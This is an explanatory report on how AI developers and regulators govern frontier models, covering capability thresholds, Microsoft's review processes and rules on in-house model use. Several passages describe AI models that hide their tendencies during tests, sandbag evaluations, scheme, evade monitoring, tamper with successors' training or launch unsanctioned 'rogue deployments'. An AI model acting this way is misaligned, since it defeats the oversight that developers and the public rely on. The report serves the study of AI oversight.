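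The case for capability tiers is that the other two terms are close to guesses. Nobody has a reliable count of the groups that would attempt a rare and catastrophic attack, and a company that wants to release a model can choose a low but defensible number. In the hospital example, an assessor who assumed 50 attempts and one who assumed 500 would reach estimates that differed tenfold, even if they agreed about the model. A test result is much easier to check, because another team can run the same test on the same model.

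The two approaches overlap in practice. Google's critical level for cyber is a capability threshold defined by the harm the capability would add, and Google bases the decision to release on an estimate of residual risk. METR quotes similar language from the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which requires developers that sign it to define measurable tiers in terms of capabilities, including at least one tier that the model has not yet reached. They may also include risk estimates or a model's propensities, meaning how it tends to behave.

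A sensible division is to let a model's tested ability trigger the process and use its estimated risk to decide what follows. If a company could avoid the upper tier with a risk estimate, it would make its most speculative estimates where it faced the least scrutiny. The American hiring guidance has the same weakness, because a promised human review can keep a use out of the upper tier before anyone has tested the review.

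Misalignment is the hardest case for either approach. Google can accept a model that has reached the tracked level if it judges the model "very unlikely" to have the tendencies that would make it dangerous. This is right in principle, because a model that could deceive its overseers but never tries to does little harm. But the evidence for that judgment is weakest for the models where it matters most, because a model at the tracked level may be able to evade basic oversight and might also be able to hide its tendencies during a test.

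### Companies that set and judge their own thresholds

The main criticism of these frameworks is that the same company writes the thresholds, decides whether its model has reached them and can change them afterwards. A company that has spent heavily on a model and sees a rival about to release a competing one has a strong incentive to find that its model falls just short of a threshold.

Google's framework lets the company decide what counts as severe harm, when residual risk is acceptable and whether to move an alert threshold. Its one-paragraph governance section mentions legal, compliance and safety reviews but names no committee or official. A newsletter analysis, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, judged the April 2026 update an improvement overall, but called that section thin and objected that the framework still relies on internal judgement with limited outside accountability.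 By comparison, Canada's directive names the official who must approve a department's use of a Level III system, its deputy head.

Disclosure also depends on Google's judgement. The company aims to share information with governments when a model reaches a critical level and poses an "unmitigated and material risk" to public safety. This provision doesn't apply if Google concludes that its safeguards are adequate, even though governments might want to check that conclusion most.

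One of the companies' replies is that the science is too young for fixed rules. Google acknowledges that its assessments often involve subjective analysis, and expects its framework to change substantially as it learns more. Anthropic (2026) likewise said that two years of using its policy had revealed shortcomings as well as benefits, and that version 3.0 would make its decisions more transparent and accountable. Anthropic had also never promised to keep its rules unchanged, and had warned in earlier versions that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones.

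A second reply is that if one company holds back a dangerous model and a rival releases an equally dangerous one, attackers will use the rival's model and the public gains little. Google says its own safeguards will protect society only if all relevant developers provide similar protection. It may therefore treat the added risk of a release as low when similar models with weak safeguards are already public, and may accept weaker security for the same reason.

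The competition argument is somewhat persuasive for a company that is behind or level with its rivals. It is weak for the company with the most capable model, because attackers do not yet have access to an equivalent. It also works badly as a general rule. If every developer matched its competitors' weakest safeguards, one careless release would lower the standard for all of them, and each company could truthfully say it had added almost nothing to the risk.

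Outside checks are increasing. Google had independent testers examine Gemini 4 Argon for all three misuse risks, and Anthropic's policy now provides for external review. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and follow it, so ignoring a published commitment can break the law. But the law lets each company define the thresholds, and a developer can rewrite a commitment it finds inconvenient and comply with the new version.

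The companies have explained why thresholds have to change, but not why readers should have to take a change on trust. A developer could test its current model against both the old and new thresholds and publish the results. If the model fell below both, the revision would have made no immediate difference. If it had reached the old threshold but not the new one, readers would know which safeguards the revision had removed.

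## Microsoft: one company with both kinds of framework

Microsoft builds AI models, sells AI products and uses AI in its own offices, so it has a framework of each kind. Its Responsible AI Standard sets internal rules for the AI it builds or uses, and staff send the riskiest uses to a special review. Its Frontier Governance Framework covers only the most capable models, and Microsoft uses it to rate what each model could help someone do.

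Microsoft wrote the first version of the Standard in 2019 and has recently rebuilt it, according to Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026). A Developer Chapter covers the models, platforms and applications Microsoft builds. A new Deployer Chapter covers applications it gets from other companies for its own staff or for visitors to its websites. A tool Microsoft builds for its own staff comes under the Developer Chapter, although Microsoft is also the deployer.

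Some requirements apply to every model, platform or application, while others apply only in particular scenarios, such as frontier models, agents, or chatbots that remember their users and might encourage emotional dependence. For generative AI, employees answer a few factual questions, and software then selects the relevant requirements. Nearly 2,500 generative AI features and products went through review between July 2025 and June 2026. Microsoft doesn't give the questions or the rules that turn the answers into a risk level.

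### What triggers a sensitive uses review

A project needs a sensitive uses review if its foreseeable use or misuse could do any of the following:

- have a consequential effect on someone's legal status or life opportunities;
- cause significant physical or psychological injury;
- restrict or undermine human rights.

The application summariser from the earlier examples would meet the first condition, because it can affect who gets a job. Under the American federal test, its owner could argue that the summary is not a principal basis for the decision. That argument would not help under Microsoft's test, because Microsoft considers what could happen, including through misuse. But someone still has to decide what counts as "consequential" or "significant".

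Microsoft's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* submission describes a separate category of restricted uses, which the company's Office of Responsible AI defines and updates. Under the Deployer Chapter, a purchased application can't go ahead if its use is restricted, but a sensitive use can go ahead once reviewers have decided what extra safeguards it needs.

Microsoft's training page *Put responsible AI frameworks in action* gives the fullest account of the review itself, though it describes an older version of the process. An employee who recognised a sensitive use reported it through a central tool. A local specialist, called a Responsible AI Champ, gathered the facts with the Office of Responsible AI and looked for guidance in similar cases. New or difficult cases went to a working group of Aether, an internal advisory committee, and senior executives decided the most important ones. Reviewers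 could ask for technical changes, staff training or a narrower scope, or advise the team to drop the project.

The process depends on an employee reporting the case, and that employee may be a salesperson who wants the sale. Microsoft now also sorts generative AI projects with its questionnaire, which should catch some cases that nobody reports.

### A police force asks for face recognition

On the same training page, Microsoft describes a law enforcement agency that wanted to use face recognition to check drivers at traffic stops, speed up check-in at prisons, and confirm prisoners' identities as they moved around inside. The working group declined to support the traffic-stop use, and the agency dropped it after Microsoft explained why. The group allowed a trial of the two prison uses if people kept control of the system, staff received training, and the agency came back before extending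 it to anything else.

The reviewers thought the technology was not mature enough for traffic stops, where a mistake could lead to a wrongful arrest. If a system wrongly matched one innocent driver in 1,000 to a wanted person, police checking 10,000 innocent drivers would get about ten false matches, each at the roadside with an officer who may expect danger. In a prison, staff usually know who should be there and have time to check again.

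A capability test would have given the same result for all three purposes, because the technology was the same. The case is also good evidence that the review can stop a use, but it is only one case, and Microsoft chose to publish it without naming the customer or giving a date.

### The latest year's cases

Microsoft counts more than 450 sensitive use cases between July 2025 and June 2026, about a quarter of the more than 1,900 since 2019. Of that year's cases, more than 30% involved agents or other autonomous tools. Nearly 30%, or about 135, were custom systems for particular customers. Of those, about 28 were in healthcare and life sciences and 13 or 14 in financial services.

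These figures measure the reviewers' workload, but not how much the reviews changed the projects. Microsoft doesn't say how many cases it approved unchanged, approved with conditions or refused.

One case that Microsoft describes in detail is Copilot Cowork, an agent that can send emails and manage calendars in a customer's Microsoft 365 account. It needed a review because of its agentic capabilities, although none of the three conditions mentions autonomy. Microsoft seems to treat an agent's power to act as a reason to expect one of the listed harms.

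The team tested whether Cowork would produce harmful content, stick to its task and resist prompt injection. Cowork can access only what its user can, and it must ask before it sends or changes anything, unless the user gave permission in the original instructions. That exception could matter if a user writes "summarise the meeting and email it to everyone", because Cowork might treat the instruction as permission and send an inaccurate summary that nobody has read.

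Cowork also refuses to evaluate individual employees' performance. This control is useful in cases like the meeting summariser that a manager began using to appraise staff, because it doesn't depend on anyone reporting the change of purpose. A manager might still get round it by asking who missed the most deadlines.

Copilot Health, another reviewed product, answers questions using a person's health records and data from wearable devices. Reviewers worried that it might rely on poor sources or answer without enough information. For example, a user who asks about calf pain may not mention a recent long flight. The team ranked sources by credibility, made the tool ask follow-up questions, and had more than 250 clinicians evaluate it with members of the public. Microsoft released it in May 2026 to selected adults in the United States.

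In both cases Microsoft describes the tests in more detail than the results. It reports that Cowork showed "a higher degree of resistance" to attacks, but doesn't give the attacks' success rate or a baseline. A hospital that wanted to build on Copilot Health would learn that clinicians had checked it, but not how often they found a dangerous answer.

### The company's own staff tools

*Responsible AI* describes how Microsoft's IT department reviews its AI projects, more than 80 of which were under way when the paper was written. A team registers its tool during design and names the champion who should review it. The team faces extra requirements if it reports, for example, a sensitive use or a plan to publish the tool outside the company. Before launch the team documents the data, the possible harms and the safeguards. Experts from the Office of Responsible AI, security and privacy review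 the project if it is a sensitive use or includes generative AI.

A champion often works in the same part of the company as the people who built the tool, so a tool that needs only the champion's approval gets a less independent check than one reviewed by the Office of Responsible AI. The champion's position is much like a bank's first line of defence, while the Office is closer to the second.

Even a simple tool can be hard to classify. One of the department's agents tells employees what the campus restaurants are serving, and Microsoft suggests it could especially help people with allergies. A wrong answer about peanuts could put one of them in hospital. The agent might therefore meet the condition about physical injury if employees rely on it to avoid allergens, but not if they use it only to choose lunch. Microsoft doesn't say how it classified the agent.

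The human resources department uses Copilot to summarise employees' questions and draft replies about benefits and policies. An adviser reviews and finishes each reply, and Microsoft restricts access to personal data. Microsoft reports that advisers handle 20% more cases. Some of that gain surely comes from faster research, but some could come from less careful checking. Microsoft can't separate the two using the number of cases alone, but it could by regularly checking a sample of replies against the policies.

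### The Frontier Governance Framework

Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) applies to models that count as frontier models under laws such as the EU AI Act and California's frontier AI law. It also applies when Microsoft fine-tunes a model using more than a third of the computing power used to train the original.

Microsoft assesses models in two stages. It first tests general abilities, such as scientific reasoning, planning and software engineering, which it treats as early signs of dangerous abilities. It does this during and after training, before deployment, and then at least every six months. It uses only benchmarks on which the best models typically score below 70%, because easier tests can't distinguish between strong models. A model that shows "frontier capabilities" then gets a deeper assessment of the dangers themselves, but Microsoft doesn't specify a score that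 triggers this.

The deeper assessment rates each tracked capability as low, medium, high or critical. If a model is rated low or medium, Microsoft can release it under its ordinary rules. High and critical ratings require more safeguards.

| Tracked capability | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN weapons | Meaningfully helps an expert with a new threat, or a moderately skilled person with a known one | Helps an expert with a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a known one much easier for a low-skilled person |
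| Cyberattacks | Helps attackers with low to medium skill carry out highly disruptive attacks | Helps low-skilled attackers exploit major weaknesses, or well-resourced experts defeat hardened targets |
| Advanced autonomy | Does several days' worth of varied work alone, or nearly all coding at expert level | Fully automates AI research at a fraction of the labour cost |
| Loss of control | Not yet defined | Not yet defined |
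| Harmful manipulation | Not yet defined | Not yet defined |

Microsoft added the last two capabilities in February 2026. It says it is still researching how to test for them and how much risk to accept, so it has no published rule for deciding when either one makes a model too dangerous.

A model rated high must be protected against most cybercrime groups and insiders, with encrypted weights and restricted access. Microsoft says models rated critical will need stronger measures that the industry has not fully developed. It also adds safeguards against misuse, such as refusals and monitoring, until the rating falls to medium or low. It promises to pause development and deployment if it can't reduce a risk enough.

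Executives responsible for AI governance, or their delegates, make the final decision. They need a case that the risk is now low or medium, that the model's benefits outweigh the remaining risk, and that customers can deploy the model safely.

The initial rating is supposed to come before safeguards, but safeguards can still affect it. A model is rated low for CBRN weapons if it "does not respond" to dangerous questions, so a model capable of explaining how to make a weapon could qualify by refusing to. Anyone who stole the weights could remove the refusal. Assessors may also consider the effect of planned safeguards in the surrounding product. Microsoft does tell them to draw out a model's full abilities, including by fine-tuning, which should reveal hidden knowledge if done thoroughly. A stricter rule would ignore refusals until the second rating.

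### From a frontier model to a hiring tool

Suppose Microsoft trains a new frontier model, and its own recruiters want to use it to summarise job applications. The published documents suggest the following sequence.

| Step | What reviewers decide | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Capability assessment | Whether the model could help with a weapon or cyberattack, or work autonomously at a dangerous level | Assessors, including outsiders where appropriate |
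| Model release | Whether safeguards have reduced those risks to medium or low | Executives or their delegates |
| Registration of the tool | Whether summarising applications is a sensitive use | The team and its champion, with the Office of Responsible AI |
| Release of the tool | Whether it is fair, accurate and secure enough for hiring | The Office of Responsible AI with security, privacy and other experts |
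| Monitoring | Whether recruiters still use it as planned | The team that owns the tool |

The documents that accompany the model connect the two frameworks. Microsoft says they should identify remaining risks, such as discrimination, that depend on how people use the model, and it expects whoever builds or deploys the final product to test for them. Recruiters using the model therefore still need their own fairness test, even if the model has a low risk rating for weapons.

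Microsoft says less about how information gets from the people reviewing a use back to the people assessing the model. If the recruiting team later connected the model to powerful new tools, its reviewers might discover abilities that the first assessment missed. The framework requires a new capability assessment after a material change in a deployed model's risk, but doesn't name anyone who must tell the assessors about it. It is also unclear whether use by Microsoft's own staff counts as deployment. If it doesn't, employees could use a model before the executives have approved it.

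The sequence is different when the model comes from another company. Microsoft's framework governs models that Microsoft develops, but many of its products also use other developers' models. Unless Microsoft fine-tunes such a model heavily, the capability rating comes from the original developer's framework, and Microsoft is in much the same position as any other customer. Microsoft still applies its own reviews to the product.

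In 2023 Microsoft described a joint board with OpenAI that would review frontier models before release, according to *2023 UK AI Safety Summit Response (Microsoft)*, a summary in AGORA, a database of AI policy documents. The 2026 framework doesn't mention that board or specify who would resolve a disagreement if Microsoft thought an OpenAI model was more dangerous than OpenAI did.

### What Microsoft published about MAI-Thinking-1

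MAI-Thinking-1, a general-purpose reasoning model that Microsoft introduced in June 2026, shows how hard it is to follow the process from outside. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), the technical report, describes a model that uses about 34.7 billion parameters for each token (a word or piece of a word) and learned from 33.55 trillion tokens before reinforcement learning. A common rule of thumb gives the computation:

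$$6 \times (34.7 \times 10^{9}) \times (33.55 \times 10^{12}) \approx 7 \times 10^{24} \text{ operations}$$

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. MAI-Thinking-1 would therefore fall below that threshold unless reinforcement learning added more than 3 × 10²⁴ operations, which can't be determined from the estimate.

Microsoft AI says that structured tests of dangerous capabilities were "out of scope for this release". That is consistent with the framework if the model fell outside it, or if the first-stage tests found nothing that called for a deeper assessment. The technical report doesn't say which was the case. Microsoft AI's *MAI-thinking-1 model card* gives no risk level, although Microsoft promises in the framework to publish the classification of models it covers. The card's entry for acceptable use contains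 only a note that the provider, Microsoft, hasn't supplied the information. The card dates from the private preview, before the wider release in August.

Microsoft did test the model's safeguards. Its most persistent kind of attack, which adapts to the model's answers, succeeded 26.8% of the time, about the same as against Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. That is weak protection if the model can provide a lot of useful information about weapons, but it matters little if the model can provide none. Microsoft left out the test that would measure this.

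Microsoft's internal red team also did not test the model's use of tools, though the company later listed agentic risks among its main concerns for this model. Other teams may have tested those risks before August.

### What outsiders have checked

Nearly all of this evidence comes from Microsoft, which chose the cases and wrote the accounts. The most detailed outside assessment, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria taken from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and the highest was Anthropic's, at 34%. The median was zero on the criterion of having an executive in charge of risk. Microsoft got 25% on it because it mentioned a related role without describing it in detail.

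Stelling and colleagues scored the 2025 version of Microsoft's framework, so the 2026 changes might alter its result. They scored only written commitments, so a company's score may not reflect how carefully it tests its models or whether it follows its framework. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) considers a wider range of evidence, but Microsoft was not among the nine developers it graded in July 2026.

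Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* announces agreements with the American and British governments' AI institutes to test the company's frontier models and safeguards. These tests could check a capability rating, but they would be less useful for checking a sensitive uses review, where the dispute is usually about people and purposes rather than what the model can do.

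Outside researchers found that an attacker could use Copilot to open files without leaving the usual entry in the audit log, a control that customers would rely on to investigate misuse. Microsoft says it fixed the fault, searched more than 90 million other security logs, and found no evidence that anyone had exploited it. The researchers could find the fault because they could use Copilot, but they had no such access to the sensitive uses reviews.

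Microsoft could make those reviews easier to judge without naming its customers. It could publish how many of the 450 cases it approved unchanged, changed or refused, with a short reason for each refusal. It could also have an outside reviewer examine a random sample, including projects that the first questionnaire classed as low-risk.

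## What developers must report about in-house use of their models

Microsoft's frontier framework leaves it unclear whether use by the company's own staff counts as deployment. This matters for every frontier developer because employees usually work with a new model for weeks or months before customers can. OpenAI's staff used GPT-4 for about six months before its launch, as Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues note in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026). Anthropic's staff had an early version of Mythos Preview, a model with advanced hacking abilities, from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it on 7 April.

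### Why in-house use carries extra risk

The models a developer uses in-house are often its most capable, and staff may use versions without the refusals built into the customer product. Some of these models can access the company's code, training systems and security controls. An ordinary company that tiered its AI agents by access would put these models in the top tier. A misaligned model with this access could tamper with the training or testing of its successor, and customers might then receive a flawed model that seemed safe.

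AI also does much of the work at these companies. Claude writes a "large majority" of the code that Anthropic merges into its production software, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). Anthropic believes that AI makes its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure that Anthropic's staff became four times as productive on average with Mythos Preview. These figures can both be true if the fourfold gain applies to only part of the work. If coding takes up 60% of a project and AI makes it four times as fast, the project still needs 40% + 15% = 55% of the old time, so it goes only about 1.8 times as fast.

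In its August *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic claims that some kinds of misalignment are less likely to cause catastrophic harm through outside use than through use inside the company.

The gap between the models that staff and customers can use may now grow. On 30 November Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Its chief executive, Amodei (2026), writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the risk of losing control of a model depends partly on whether developers will withhold it, by choice or by law, if they see signs of trouble. But a company can withhold a model from customers and still use it internally. If Anthropic's staff keep using new models during the pause, outsiders will depend on reports about in-house use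 to learn what those models can do.

### What the three frameworks require

The Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic frameworks all cover in-house use, but they mostly do not require a model to pass a test before staff can use it.

| Developer | Main requirements that affect in-house use |
|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Full tests before the first release outside the company; periodic review of misalignment risk, including sensitive in-house uses, once a model reaches the tracked level for stealth |
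| OpenAI | Security controls during development for a model at the High threshold; further safeguards during development at Critical |
| Anthropic | A designated officer approves relevant deployment decisions; a published analysis within 30 days of finding that an in-house model poses significantly greater risks than earlier ones |

Google's main tests may come after months of in-house use, since an outside release triggers them. OpenAI's rule applies earlier, but only to models that reach its High threshold, so staff can use a model just below that threshold without the extra controls.

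Anthropic has the most detailed rules on reporting. Every three to six months it publishes a risk report covering all its public models and any in-house model that could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than those in earlier reports. At a minimum, this includes any model the company uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research. The report must also discuss whether decisions made since the last report to start using such models still appear reasonable.

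The 30-day deadline starts when Anthropic decides that a model is significantly riskier, not when staff begin to use it. If the company decided this six weeks after first use, it could publish ten weeks after first use and still comply with its policy.

### A survey from November 2025, and what has changed

A survey published in November 2025 by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, gives the most direct comparison of in-house safeguards. Answers from OpenAI, xAI, Z.ai, Anthropic and Google DeepMind varied widely. One company had no formal risk management requirements for in-house use, while another required the same effort as for an outside release. One finished its outside safety tests before staff used a model widely, and another finished them only afterwards. A third completed the tests for scheming (secretly working against its developer), situational awareness and cyberattacks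 before wide in-house use.

OpenAI answered by citing its rule for models that have reached or are forecast to reach the Critical threshold, and said it had no models at that level. The answer covers what OpenAI would do about a future model but gives little information about the models its staff were using at the time.

When the survey asked about particular safeguards, two companies said they restricted access to model versions without refusals, and one of them also said it kept logs of all in-house use for at least 30 days. None selected the option of analysing every in-house interaction for abnormal activity, though one replied that its safeguards depended on the product, the type of harm and the use. The answers were self-reported, and a company with good safeguards might have answered vaguely to protect them.

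California's law has since taken effect, in January 2026, so large developers must now publish how they manage catastrophic risks from in-house use. A company that still had no formal requirements would struggle to write that document honestly. Charnock and colleagues report that OpenAI has described how it monitors its in-house coding agents for misalignment. Anthropic plans to log all critical AI development work in one place and have AI search the logs for problems, including suspicious behaviour by staff or models. This is one of its public goals, which it says are not hard commitments.

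### What companies and outside reviewers have reported

Anthropic put Mythos Preview through a 24-hour review before using it widely in-house. According to Delaney and colleagues, the review included checks for sandbagging, where a model deliberately does badly on a test to hide what it can do. Anthropic published its full analysis, *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), on the day it announced the model. The company called Mythos Preview the best-aligned model it had released, but found that it sometimes took concerning actions.

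A review that lasts a day can find common faults but will probably miss rare ones. Suppose a model does something dangerous once in every 10,000 tasks, and the reviewers run 1,000 tasks. Their chance of seeing the problem even once is

$$1 - 0.9999^{1000} \approx 10\%$$

If staff then give the model a million tasks over six weeks, they should expect about 100 cases. Most of the protection therefore has to come from monitoring after staff start using the model.

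Anthropic's August risk report covers a model the company calls Model 2 and has no plans to release, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). Staff use it heavily to write software and automate engineering work, according to SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026). Model 2 scored 62.8% on a test of how well a model can substitute for Anthropic's researchers, against 54.8% for Mythos Preview, according to the newsletter commentary *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026). Anthropic also raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing recent security incidents that involved its models.

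Anthropic published the report on 14 August, but it covered events only up to 15 July. That is the longest gap the company's policy allows, and thezvi argued that a month now seems long, though it would have been fine a year earlier.

The report also disclosed that from May 2025 to April 2026, filters meant to stop Claude from helping with biological weapons did not run on contractors' chats. The gap affected 133 million chats over eleven months, or roughly 400,000 a day. Nearly all were presumably harmless, and a company knows far more about its contractors than about anonymous customers. But someone who looked only at the safeguards on Anthropic's public product would have assumed that the filters covered contractors too. Readers learned of the gap only because Anthropic chose to report it, about four months after it closed.

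Outsiders have begun to check such accounts. In a pilot that began in February 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable in-house models (METR, *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, 2026). METR concluded that the companies' in-house agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without people knowing (METR, *Progress Report*, 2026). This finding concerns what the agents could do rather than what they had done, but it is stronger evidence than a company's description of itself because METR had seen the models and non-public information about their use.

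This kind of access can also reveal weak evidence. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* examined Anthropic's claim that its Opus 4.6 model could not easily do the job of an entry-level researcher. Most of Anthropic's autonomy tests had become too easy to settle the question, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. Those employees know the work better than any outsider does, but their employer wants to use the model.

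### California, New York and the European Union

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act explicitly address in-house use, in nearly identical terms. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary code that sets out one way to comply with the EU AI Act, covers it less directly.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU Code of Practice |
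|---|---|---|---|
| Applies | Since January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 | Since 2025, to companies that sign |
| Who reports on in-house use | Large frontier developers | Large frontier developers whose models have a link to New York | Signatories whose models pose systemic risk |
| Regular report | Summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from in-house use | The same | Report on each model, including how the developer has used it |
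| When | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule | The same | When the model goes on the market, with updates after material changes |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | European AI Office |
| Serious incidents | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | Within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity |

California and New York both define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and they use the same revenue threshold for a large developer, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) puts that threshold at $500 million a year. Microsoft's MAI-Thinking-1, at an estimated 7 × 10²⁴ operations, would fall far below the computation threshold. Smaller frontier developers must report serious incidents but don't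 have to send the regular summaries. If an incident creates an imminent risk of death or serious injury, both states shorten the reporting deadline to 24 hours.

In both states, a large developer must publish a framework that explains how it manages catastrophic risk from in-house use, including the risk that a model evades oversight. The framework must also describe how the developer reviews its safeguards before releasing a model or using it "extensively internally". According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, California's law defines a catastrophic risk as one that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, but sets no particular standards for what companies disclose.

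Companies send the regular summaries to the state in confidence, through a channel listed on Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. They must summarise "any assessment", so a company that carried out none in a given quarter may have nothing to send. A company may also propose a reasonable schedule other than every three months if it tells the office in writing (Mayer Brown, 2025).

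SB 53 defines a serious incident narrowly. Stolen model weights or a loss of control count if they result in death or injury, according to Goodwin's *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk* (2025). The theft of an in-house model might therefore not qualify if nobody has yet been hurt. However, a model that deceives its developer to get round controls can trigger a report before anyone is hurt, if its behaviour shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased. Every incident report must state whether in-house use was involved.

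After several drafts, New York's governor signed the final text of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, giving the new office power to write detailed rules (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Large developers will also have to register with the state and renew every two years. The Paypers reports fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that takes in $500 million a year.

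EU rules are less clear about a model that never leaves the company. Signatories must assess risks throughout a model's life, and METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) quotes EU guidelines under which that life begins with the main training run. Delaney and colleagues point out that the Code's definition of "use" includes use by the developer itself. Signatories must also protect against insiders and against models that try to copy themselves out. However, the detailed model report is due only when a model goes on the market. Until then, the AI Office mainly sees the company's general framework and any reports of serious incidents.

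METR's draft describes one way to meet the EU's continuous duty. A developer would run a short round of tests before giving new teams access to a model, giving the model new tools, or using it to run significant in-house operations. An organisation's own agents similarly need a new assessment whenever their access grows.

### Outside audits in Illinois and the White House accord

None of these three regimes requires a company to let outsiders check its summaries of in-house risk. Illinois's SB 315, which takes effect at the start of 2027, will come closer. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The audits will help with in-house use only if auditors can examine models that customers never see.

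A voluntary federal arrangement has earlier deadlines. On 3 December 2026 the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. The companies made the underlying commitments in an accord with President Trump in September.

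On that schedule, companies will hire their auditors a month before they know the minimum standards. This could work if the first month is spent on preparation, but a company could also agree to a narrow audit in December and resist widening it in January. The accord is voluntary, so the main penalty for missing a date would probably be embarrassment.

### The standard proposed by Delaney and colleagues

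The two state laws let companies decide what an in-house risk report should contain. Delaney and colleagues wrote their April 2026 guide to fill that gap, with one format meant to satisfy California, New York and the EU. The guide focuses on autonomous misbehaviour, in which a model takes harmful action on its own initiative, and on insiders, such as employees or contractors, who misuse, steal or secretly alter a model.

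For each threat, the company should make a safety case that considers means, motive and opportunity, much as a detective would.

| | Autonomous misbehaviour | Insiders |
|---|---|---|
| Means | The model can't cause serious harm, or can't do so unnoticed | The model gives an insider little help beyond what public models offer |
| Motive | Tests and records of past behaviour suggest that it would not try | The company vets its staff and follows up warning signs |
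| Opportunity | Limits on access, together with monitoring, would stop or catch it | Few people have access, and the company can see what they do with it |

Delaney and colleagues expect arguments about a model's means to weaken first, because models keep getting more capable. Arguments about opportunity hold up best when the company regularly has people, or other models, try to defeat its controls. Delaney and colleagues expect motive to matter most in the long run, since a very capable model with wide access might have both the means and the opportunity. Motive is also the hardest to measure, because a model may behave well only when it suspects it is being tested.

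They want companies to give evidence on all three factors so that one mistake doesn't undo the whole case. The benefit depends on whether the factors fail separately. If each argument had a 10% chance of being wrong and the three were independent, all would fail together with probability

$$0.1 \times 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.1\%$$

But a model that can hide its motives in a test may also be better at avoiding monitoring. If one hidden ability defeated all three arguments, the chance could be as high as 10%. A report should therefore explain why the arguments would not all fail for the same reason.

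A developer must report on a model that is riskier than anything it has released, for example because the model is more capable or has fewer safeguards. If the model undermines the last safety case, the developer has 14 days to send the regulator a new one. Otherwise it reports every three months. If the 14 days had begun when Mythos Preview was first used on 24 February, the regulator would have had a report by 10 March, four weeks before the public announcement. Under a quarterly schedule alone, the report might not have been due until late May.

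Companies would also have to give the best arguments against their own conclusions and explain any evidence they left out. Material on insiders would go to regulators in a separate confidential annex, because describing the defences could help someone get past them.

The proposal is too lenient in one respect, because a company need only argue that in-house use adds no meaningful risk beyond that of publicly available AI. A rival's more dangerous model would then raise the baseline, as it would under Google's rule on releases. Anthropic's policy is better in one respect, because when such a comparison plays a major part in a decision to go ahead, it requires approval from executives, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that oversees the company.

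The guide also leaves out unintentional mistakes, such as faulty code from a model given a task beyond its abilities. It describes these as important but outside its scope. A company would still need ordinary controls on access and testing to catch them, and they may well be much more common than sabotage.

Charnock and colleagues would instead cover any model that does privileged work, such as research, generating training data or maintaining core systems, even if customers can use the same model. This makes sense because a model is far more dangerous when it can rewrite a company's training code than when it is answering a customer's questions. If a company can report only a few things, Charnock and colleagues would start with four: which worrying behaviours it watches for and how it would respond, how its in-house models differ from its public ones, what safeguards it has, and how much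 of the work on training systems a human expert reviews.

### Three gaps in the laws

In *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (January 2026), Kwon and Casper examined the EU rules, the two state laws and a proposed federal bill, and found three gaps. Later events have narrowed some of them.

The first gap is that neither state defines "extensively", so nobody outside a company can say when an experiment becomes in-house use that requires a review. Both states also define deployment as making a model available to a third party, so in-house use doesn't trigger the public report on a new model. The final New York law kept this link between deployment and the report, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The new office has the power to write rules and could use it to define "extensively", perhaps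 by the number of staff or the kind of work.

The second gap is that models inside a company change continuously, while most reports come at fixed intervals. Companies also decide for themselves which changes are significant. Suppose a company counts only a gain of 10% or more, and a model gains 5% from each of ten updates in a quarter. No single update leads to a report, yet by the end the model has improved by

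$$1.05^{10} - 1 \approx 63\%$$

Anthropic's 30-day rule and the 14-day deadline proposed by Delaney and colleagues would shorten the wait after a large change. The guide also warns that small changes can add up to a new risk, and uses the quarterly report to catch them. But the rule applies only to Anthropic, and the proposal is not binding. Legislators could close more of this gap by naming events that always require a new assessment, such as giving a model access to training systems.

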